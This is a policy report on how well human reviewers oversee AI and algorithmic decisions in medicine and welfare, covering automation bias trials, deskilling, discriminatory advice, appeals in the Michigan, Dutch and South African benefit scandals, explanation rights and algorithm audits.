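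The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong. For example, finding 20 missed cancers easily justifies 19 unnecessary scans, but stopping 20 mistaken payments does not justify wrongly refusing benefits to 19 people.

Many studies compare doctors who use an AI tool to doctors who don't, which shows whether the tool helps the doctor. To judge an oversight rule, a regulator needs to know whether a doctor using the tool does better than the tool alone.

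### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing one from CORA, a system built on a language model, with links to the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

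CORA clearly helped the doctors, but those who used it scored about five percentage points below the 87.5% that CORA would have scored alone. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases and that the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those. They also rejected 67 of its 644 correct answers, mostly by sticking to a wrong answer of their own.

The links had a mixed effect. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they saw no support. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support.

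Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since both groups had access to AI, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

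*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-ray images before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

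Pathologists have done much better in recent studies. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and pathologists made a wrong diagnosis by adopting its error in only 12 of those. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases.

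These studies differ in the difficulty of the task, the frequency of errors and the way they define automation bias, so nobody should average their results into a general human error rate. An agency can't assume that its reviewers will catch a third of errors, or nine tenths, so it has to measure how many they catch at work.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own assessments.

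Agreement between a reviewer and the software adds little evidence when both rely on the same information. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1. The software also gives 3 to 1. If the two opinions were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. But if both rest on the same shadow, the chance is still close to 75%.

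The software in this research ranked patients better than 78% of the 227 radiologists did, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report that includes a talk by one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. Its predictions helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the software's confidence was high. Uncertain predictions made performance worse.

The effect of AI assistance also varies widely between radiologists, which average results don't show. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. In the mammography experiment, experience gave some protection against wrong advice, but a hospital still can't choose good reviewers by seniority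 alone.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

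When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included AI working alone, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

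The table gives four examples. The hotel and bird results come from one experiment in the 2024 analysis. The fracture figures are sensitivities from *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*. It pooled different studies for each column and found only three studies of people using AI.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
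| Finding fractures on CT scans | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |

Only in the bird task, where people were better than the AI, did the pair do best.

Recent trials of doctors fit this pattern. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone. The doctors often left out useful steps the AI had suggested. If they had included these steps, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three other randomised trials of doctors using language models, and the combination did not automatically outperform the AI alone in any of them.

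Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and ask more questions, so these experiments probably understate what doctors add in practice.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who relies on a system for years might lose the ability to spot its errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

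This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain the fall in detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods, only 19 doctors took part, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The researchers still found 31% lower odds of detection after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how quickly the doctors worked.

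Later results are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for three years and found no decline in their performance when they worked without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the software and that the study did not examine beginners separately.

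In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after AI was no different from the rate before it. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.95 times the odds before, with a plausible range from 0.82 to 1.11. The Polish ratio of 0.69 is below that range, so a loss of that size is unlikely among the Norwegian doctors, although the two studies counted different growths.

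On balance, the evidence doesn't show that AI generally erodes skill in colonoscopy. But even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 examinations before the study. Nobody in the study had learned the procedure with AI from the start, and the risk may be greatest for doctors who do.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Oversight rules often rely on reviewers to stop discrimination as well as mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether they do in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy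 Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

An American experiment gave similar results. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Names and affiliations signalled each candidate's race. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* gives the main result in its title.

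The results are poor because a recommendation to interview one of two equally qualified people doesn't look like an error. Discrimination shows up in the totals across many decisions, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time doesn't see.

Public officials can also add their own bias. ZEW (2023), a policy brief from a German economic research institute, summarises research on American judges who receive algorithmic recommendations. One study found that judges commonly overruled the recommendations in ways that harmed defendants. In another, following the recommendations would have considerably reduced imprisonment without reducing public safety. A rule could limit this danger by letting one official depart from the system's recommendation in a person's favour but requiring a second official to agree to any decision harsher than the system recommended.

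### Green's argument and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. The rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Yet the promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the system could be approved through a public process.

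An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions a case where oversight succeeded, in which British child welfare workers corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article concludes that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight, which is similar to Green's demand for evidence.

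Weak human review is better than none only if reviewers seldom change correct outputs to wrong ones. In the dermatology study, they did this more than twice as often as they corrected the system's errors.

Much of the evidence against human reviewers comes from tasks in which the reviewer and the system see the same information. People add more when they know something the system doesn't, as radiologists did when they had contextual information. Australia's aged care assessors are in this position because they have met the older person.

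Giving claimants a hearing is another good reason to involve a person, but an agency that does so for this reason should not claim that review makes the system accurate. Green is right that the agency should have to produce the evidence. If it offers human review as a safeguard, it should know how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add.

### Improving review

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's output may not stop them from adopting its errors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The dermatology doctors also gave an answer before they saw CORA's, and many still abandoned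 correct ones. Recording a first judgement is still worthwhile because it lets the hospital count how often the system changed a decision for better or worse.

Hiding the system's output from the reviewer, as the DWP does, prevents automation bias but deprives the reviewer of useful evidence. It therefore suits cases where an independent second opinion is more useful than a better-informed one. None of the trials described above tested this approach. The agency also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between the reviewer and the system, preferably by referring the case to another person.

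Showing reviewers how uncertain the system is has better support, though some results conflict. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped.

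The 2024 meta-analysis, by contrast, found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence. The traffic light may have worked because it came from other models instead of the one that made the error. It would be less useful against mistakes that all the models share.

Explanations are a weaker remedy. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, although in the 2026 update, studies that included explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. In a randomised study cited by *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not stop biased recommendations from misleading clinicians. An explanation helps if the reviewer can check it quickly against the patient or the file, but a plausible one can also make a wrong answer convincing, as CORA's sources did.

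There is little evidence that limiting each reviewer's caseload helps them catch a system's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make its effects more severe. The study had few cases of automation bias, so it could have missed a difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This suggests giving reviewers the original documents and time to read them, rather than only reducing their caseloads.

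An agency can also insert test cases with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work. No trial cited here tests this method either, but it directly measures whether reviewers notice errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true share of errors they catch is probably between 26% and 55%. The agency should also plant correct outputs in difficult cases, or it will reward reviewers for rejecting everything. It must remove all test cases before they can affect a patient's treatment or a claimant's payment.

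The most promising change is to have people review only the cases the system is uncertain about. Suppose the earlier system, which made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, marks 200 cases as uncertain, including 40 of the errors. If reviewers again catch 40% of errors and overturn 2% of correct outputs, they correct 16 errors and introduce about 3. This is a net reduction of about 13 errors from 200 reviews, compared with one from 1,000 reviews before. Reviewers may overturn more correct outputs in uncertain cases because these are harder, but they would have to overturn 10% of the correct outputs to cancel the benefit.

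Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, the best design gives each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

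Under this approach, nobody reviews the 800 confident cases, so the ten errors among them are missed. A system can also give a wrong answer with high confidence when a patient is unlike those in its training data. The agency therefore needs reviewers to check a random sample of confident cases without seeing the system's output.

### Letting a system act alone

If a system does better without a reviewer, the logical next step is to let it decide some cases alone. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol want radiologists and AI to split the work instead of duplicating it. The FDA has already allowed IDx-DR, the system for diabetic eye disease, to read images on its own.

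Eye screening is a good candidate for autonomous AI because the software answers one question and specialists can establish the right answer. A person with diabetes can get a result during an ordinary appointment instead of waiting for an eye doctor. The fair comparison is with the care the patient would otherwise receive, which may be a long wait or no examination. An autonomous system still needs a backup for photographs it can't grade, which were common in the Thai clinics that used Google's system.

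Suppose software clears the 300 most clearly normal of 1,000 chest X-rays, but three of these show disease. A radiologist who reviews all 300 finds one of the three and sends about six healthy people for unnecessary scans. The review causes more errors than it corrects, though a hospital might reasonably still consider it worthwhile because missing a lung cancer is far worse than an extra scan. However, the review takes five hours at a minute per image, and the radiologist might find more disease by spending that time on the other 700.

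The main objection is that studies of AI working alone on stored cases don't show what happens when a hospital removes the human reader. The breast-screening studies PRAIM and MASAI did not test that either. A hospital should want a study of the autonomous mode, or at least a shadow deployment in which radiologists read the cleared scans without knowing the software had cleared them.

A radiologist may also notice something that nobody asked about. Software that looks for diabetic eye disease can assess it correctly and still miss another disease in the same photograph. A chest X-ray is normal only if it shows no important findings, so software that makes this judgment needs testing on rare conditions as well as common ones. Omissions are also a known weakness of language models, and Wu and colleagues found that they accounted for more than 80% of severe errors in AI treatment advice.

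A faulty update also affects every clinic that installs it, like a wrong line of code in a benefits system. This is a strong reason to run random checks and have a quick way to switch the system off, but it doesn't justify having people read every scan if they would miss the same errors.

It is reasonable to let an AI system act without a human reviewer when the task is narrow, an independent test can show whether the system was right, and a study of the system acting alone shows results at least as good as those with a reviewer. Uncertain cases should still go to a person. Some eye screening can meet these conditions now. For normal chest X-rays, whether a system can act alone depends on how well that product finds rare diseases.

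Few refusals of benefits would qualify, because the correct answer may depend on facts that are missing from the file and that often only the claimant can supply.

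## Notice, reasons and appeal

Claimants can supply facts missing from a file only if they know about the decision, can see what it is based on, and can reach someone with the power to change it.

A grant is open to people with an income below 624 rand a month. A woman applies after receiving 900 rand in May, including a 500-rand loan from her sister. The agency's software counts every deposit as income, so the agency refuses her.

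| | What she receives | What it lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The news that the agency has refused her, that software checked her bank account, and that she has 90 days to appeal | Act before the deadline |
| Reasons | The facts and the rule behind the decision: her May income was 900 rand and the limit is 624 | See that the agency counted the loan |
| Explanation | How the system reached its output and what part the output played: it counts every deposit, and without the 500 rand she would have qualified | Challenge the method as well as the result |
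| Appeal | A new decision by someone who can change the first one | Get the grant |

A claimant who could appeal but was given no reasons would have to guess which fact to dispute. Reasons would let her correct her own case, but without an explanation of how the software works, she might not discover that it makes the same mistake about everyone who borrows money.

### What appeals reveal about errors

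Appeals can also uncover errors that testing missed, because claimants know things that the agency's records leave out. If 20 people in a month win appeals over loans, the agency can correct the software for everyone, including people who never appealed. To do this, it has to record why each appeal succeeded as well as how many did.

Appeals are a poor way to count errors, though. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 700 read the letter before the deadline, 350 realise it contains a mistake, and 140 appeal. Reviewers correct 100 of the decisions, so the agency's statistics show a tenth of its wrongful refusals. Many of the rest never learned that software was involved, assumed it was right, or gave up. Mistakes in a claimant's favour rarely appear in these statistics, because few people appeal against a decision that benefits them.

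A low number of appeals may therefore mean that decisions are good or that notices are bad. Australia's aged care minister cited the small number of review requests as evidence of accuracy, although his department had changed more of the reviewed decisions than it had upheld. Lawsuits, such as those in the 71 American court dockets, reveal an even smaller share of errors.

### Michigan's unread accusations

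Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in October 2013. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. By August 2015 it had used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud. Gilman reports that many faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and that the state's annual penalty income rose from $3 million to $69 million.

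Some accusations came from income averaging, which Robodebt also used. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so people who had truthfully reported a week without work appeared to have lied.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched up to six years back, and people who had since found work had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If they didn't reply, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud. The agency then sent a demand for money that gave no factual basis, often to an old address. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding after the deadline, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. Much of this account comes from a 2019 federal appeals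 court ruling, which took the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case.

The 93% error rate comes from a later state review of over 22,000 findings, a little over half of the automated total. There is no obvious reason to think the rest were much more accurate. The harm to people is harder to establish. Gilman's article gives the number of bankruptcies as more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another.

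The few appeals that judges heard exposed the problem. One judge called the agency's evidence "laughable, were it not such a serious matter". By 2014 there were enough such cases to alert the agency, but nobody with the power to stop the system had to respond when the agency kept losing appeals. The agency continued to use the system until 2015, when it faced pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press.

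In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings, refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A class action against the agency was settled for $20 million in 2024, after about a decade. Two of the companies that worked on MiDAS paid a total of $180,000 to settle a case brought by four claimants. Another settlement, for $55 million, covers people who had to repay money before the agency had resolved their appeals, and was still awaiting final approval in April 2025.

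### Dutch parents who could not learn why

In the Netherlands, most affected parents knew that the tax authority wanted them to repay day care subsidies, but they could not find out why. The authority had adopted an automated system in 2013 to select claims for fraud checks. The system treated low income and dual nationality as signs of risk. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were about 3.5 times as likely to come under suspicion.

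Officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose day care cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000 and the parent owed €1,000. If she could document only €900 of her share, she had to return the entire €9,000. Parents also had to prove their innocence without knowing what officials suspected or which document they thought was missing. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the rule until October 2019, so even a parent who obtained the reasons and appealed in time could lose.

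Up to 30,000 parents faced accusations, and more than 1,600 children went into foster care. A parliamentary inquiry criticised an attitude of mistrust based on the assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Almost six years later, the state is still paying compensation. Officials have completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases and are now settling claims for additional damages, according to a government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. It concedes in a second letter, in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), that this date is in doubt, partly because officials are slow to handle parents' objections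 to the assessments.

One route to compensation runs through a foundation that handles about 300 claims a month but needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At its present pace it would finish about 4,600 claims by the end of 2027, but it needs to finish more than 10,000 by then. Parents there wait 180 days before anyone starts on their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

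Money is also a limited remedy for a family that the authorities have separated. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised reassessment of all the child-removal files is not going ahead for now. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti ask the government about the ruling.

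### A South African appeal without new evidence

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays 370 rand a month, less than half the food poverty line of 855 rand reported in allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). People must apply online. Software then checks government databases and bank accounts for signs of income above 624 rand a month.

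In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of this system unconstitutional. The judge, Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, made four findings that bear on how people apply and appeal:

- Online-only applications shut out eligible people who have no smartphone, computer or reliable connection.
- The databases are out of date, so they show people as employed or studying when they no longer are.
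- The bank check counts any deposit as income, including money that the applicant is holding for someone else.
- The rules barred people from submitting new evidence when they appealed.

The last rule made the appeal almost useless. The woman with the loan in the invented example could not have submitted a letter from her sister. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the organisations that brought the case put wrongful exclusions through database errors at 33% and rejected appeals at 99%. These figures come from one side of the case. A 99% rejection rate is not evidence that the refusals were right if the appeal repeats the same checks on the same data.

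The size of the effect on applicants is less clear. Wits University's opinion article *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) blames the digital process for a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million. But the April 2022 rules that made online applications compulsory also lowered the income limit, so the process can't account for the whole fall.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. He also said the system holds about 15 million people and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis".

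That objection is fair if staff must decide every application, but not if they only hear appeals. About 8.5 million people receive the grant, and another 6.5 million are in the system but don't receive it. If a tenth of those 6.5 million appealed each year and each appeal took half an hour, hearing them would require about 200 full-time staff. The Treasury's warning that the judgment could cost up to 139 billion rand a year mainly concerns a larger grant and a higher income limit, which are separate parts of the case.

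*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November.

### Rights to an explanation

Europeans can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions under the GDPR. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

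The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This right covers solely automated decisions, including scores that someone else relies on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision using a system's output. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies only if the system is listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

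Claimants can't yet count on Article 86 because the high-risk rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. The article also provides no appeal. And an agency could refuse to explain why it flagged a file by arguing that choosing files for a fraud check does not count as evaluating eligibility.

American claimants rely on the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing and told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost of more safeguards. A system's error rate is therefore relevant to how much process an agency owes.

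Lower courts have since applied these principles to software. Michigan cut off food assistance to recipients whom it matched to lists of outstanding warrants. Its notices referred only vaguely to a criminal justice disqualification, and a federal appeals court found them inadequate in *Barry v. Lyon* (2016). In *K.W. v. Armstrong* the same year, a federal court in Idaho held that an unreliable formula for setting disabled people's care budgets violated due process.

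Gilman argues that individual hearings can't repair faults that affect thousands of people, and that claimants who win get a remedy years after the harm. The Idaho case is a partial exception to the first point because the court ruled on the formula itself, but it supports the second because the claimants had sued years earlier, in 2012.

### What patients are told

A hospital's duty to tell patients that AI contributed to a diagnosis depends on the place and the type of system. The AI Act will require deployers of Annex III systems, including software that triages emergency patients, to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Software that reads scans is usually high-risk because of device law instead, so neither this duty nor Article 86 will apply to it. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. California's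 narrower rule covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes and no licensed professional reviews.

Doctors can reasonably object that they don't list every instrument they use, and that a sentence about AI on every form would soon mean nothing. Notice is most useful when it gives the patient a reason to act. A hospital should tell patients directly if no clinician read their scan, or if the clinician's findings differed from the software's on something important. For ordinary AI-assisted reading, a line in the report naming the product and version is enough, and would also help the hospital find affected patients after a recall.

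There is usually no formal appeal against a diagnosis. A patient can ask the hospital for a second reading or take copies of the images to another radiologist. American and European law gives patients a right to their records, normally within about a month, which is fast enough for a slow-growing tumour but too slow for sepsis. For emergencies, English hospitals have introduced Martha's Rule, named after a girl who died of sepsis. It lets patients and families ask a different clinical team for an urgent review without having to know whether software failed to raise an alert.

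The second reader should form an opinion before seeing the first result, and running the same software again doesn't count as a second opinion.

A patient whose result is wrongly normal has little reason to ask for reasons or an appeal. The women with interval cancers in the MASAI trial, for example, had no particular cause to question their results until symptoms appeared.

### Whether an appeal can replace earlier checks

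South Africa's Treasury told the High Court that an appeal process would mitigate wrongful exclusions, and that the government could widen it to admit new information. Other agencies could defend a poorly tested system in the same way. The argument has three premises:

1. People learn of the decision and know enough to suspect a mistake.
2. They can afford to wait for the correction.
3. They reach a reviewer who is free to depart from the output.

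An appeal corrects an error only if all three conditions hold, so the success rates at each stage multiply. If nine in ten wrongly refused people get past each stage, appeals correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the errors. If better testing would have cut wrongful refusals from 5% of applicants to 1%, appeals would have to correct 80% of the errors to do as well, and successful claimants would still have gone without money while they waited.

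None of the three systems came close to meeting these conditions.

| | Knew enough to object | Could afford to wait | Reviewer free to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Mostly not until the deadline had passed | No; the state took wages and tax refunds | Yes, for the few who reached a judge |
| Netherlands | Knew about the debt but not the reason | No; many could not afford the repayments | Not on the all-or-nothing rule before October 2019 |
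| South Africa | Knew of the refusal, but many could not get online to apply | No; the grant is meant to prevent hunger | No; the rules barred new evidence |

Twala rejected the Treasury's argument mainly on its second premise, holding that even a wider appeal would take too long for people this poor. This seems right, even if every appeal eventually succeeded.

An appeal is necessary however good the testing was, because testing can't find everything. No trial would have revealed one woman's loan from her sister, and an agency that waited for a perfect system would leave people with the mistakes of the old one. But testing can easily reveal that software counts all loans as income, and an agency has no excuse for leaving thousands of claimants to discover that error one at a time.

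Lighter checks beforehand are acceptable when a mistake would be small and easy to undo, like the extra day's wait for a British benefit advance. An agency can also make some mistakes easier to undo by continuing to pay existing recipients until it has decided their appeals. New applicants have no payments to continue, so the agency would need to decide their appeals within days or pay them provisionally. It should not collect a debt until it has confirmed that the person received the notice and any appeal is over. That rule would have cost Michigan very little, and most of the people the state accused would have kept their wages and tax refunds.

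## Independent audits and public disclosure

An algorithm audit examines a system's design, records or results against stated criteria, and what it can find depends on those criteria. An auditor can test hundreds of decisions, including ones that nobody disputed, whereas an appeal tests one decision and only happens if a claimant suspects a mistake.

### Three kinds of audit

A process audit checks whether the organisation followed its procedures, a code audit checks whether the software implements the rules correctly, and an outcome audit checks whether the results are accurate and fair.

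Suppose a city pays a heating allowance to households that earn less than €1,500 in the month they apply. Software looks up each applicant's wages in a payroll database and refuses anyone above the limit. In one winter it handles 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000.

| Audit | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Looks for a named owner, a privacy assessment, training records and a list of staff with access | Pass: every document exists |
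| Code | Runs 50 invented households with known answers | Pass: all 50 answers are right |
| Outcome | Decides 400 randomly chosen refusals again, using payslips | Fail: 60 refusals were wrong |

The payroll database is a month out of date, so someone who lost a job in October still appears to have a wage in November. The code correctly processes the figure it receives, and the invented households didn't reveal the fault because the auditor entered their wages by hand.

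The sample implies that about 300 of the 2,000 refusals were wrong, with a plausible range from 230 to 370. Wrong refusals were more common among seasonal workers in the sample. Of these 90 workers, 36 (40%) were entitled to the money, compared with 24 of the other 310 people (8%).

### What national auditors have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote an assessment framework for algorithms in 2021 because the Dutch government had no basic requirements of its own. Its report that year, *Understanding algorithms*, concluded that the government designed algorithms around its own interests rather than those of citizens.

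The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine systems in use, choosing them for their effect on people, their risk and their variety. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements. One judged whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to number plates, and one checked benefit payments.

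The other six failed for various reasons. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The identity office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The bodies that handled housing benefit, state pensions and covid support for businesses had weak controls over their computer systems. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

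Most of these findings concern process. They matter because anyone with unauthorised access could corrupt the data a pension depends on. But the auditor's summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), gives no error rate for any of the nine systems. For example, the housing-benefit system paid clear cases automatically and sent the rest to an official, but the summary doesn't show how many tenants wrongly received no benefit.

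The minister for digitisation acted on the findings at once, but the auditor called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. In June 2026, four years after the first audit, the auditor reported a similar gap in another police profiling system, iTrechter. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), its answers to questions from parliament, states that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination and had not carried out a data protection assessment. About half of the profiles the auditor examined contained no explicit justification for the personal data used. However, the police had given objective reasons for the characteristics in each profile, and a prosecutor reviewed those reasons.

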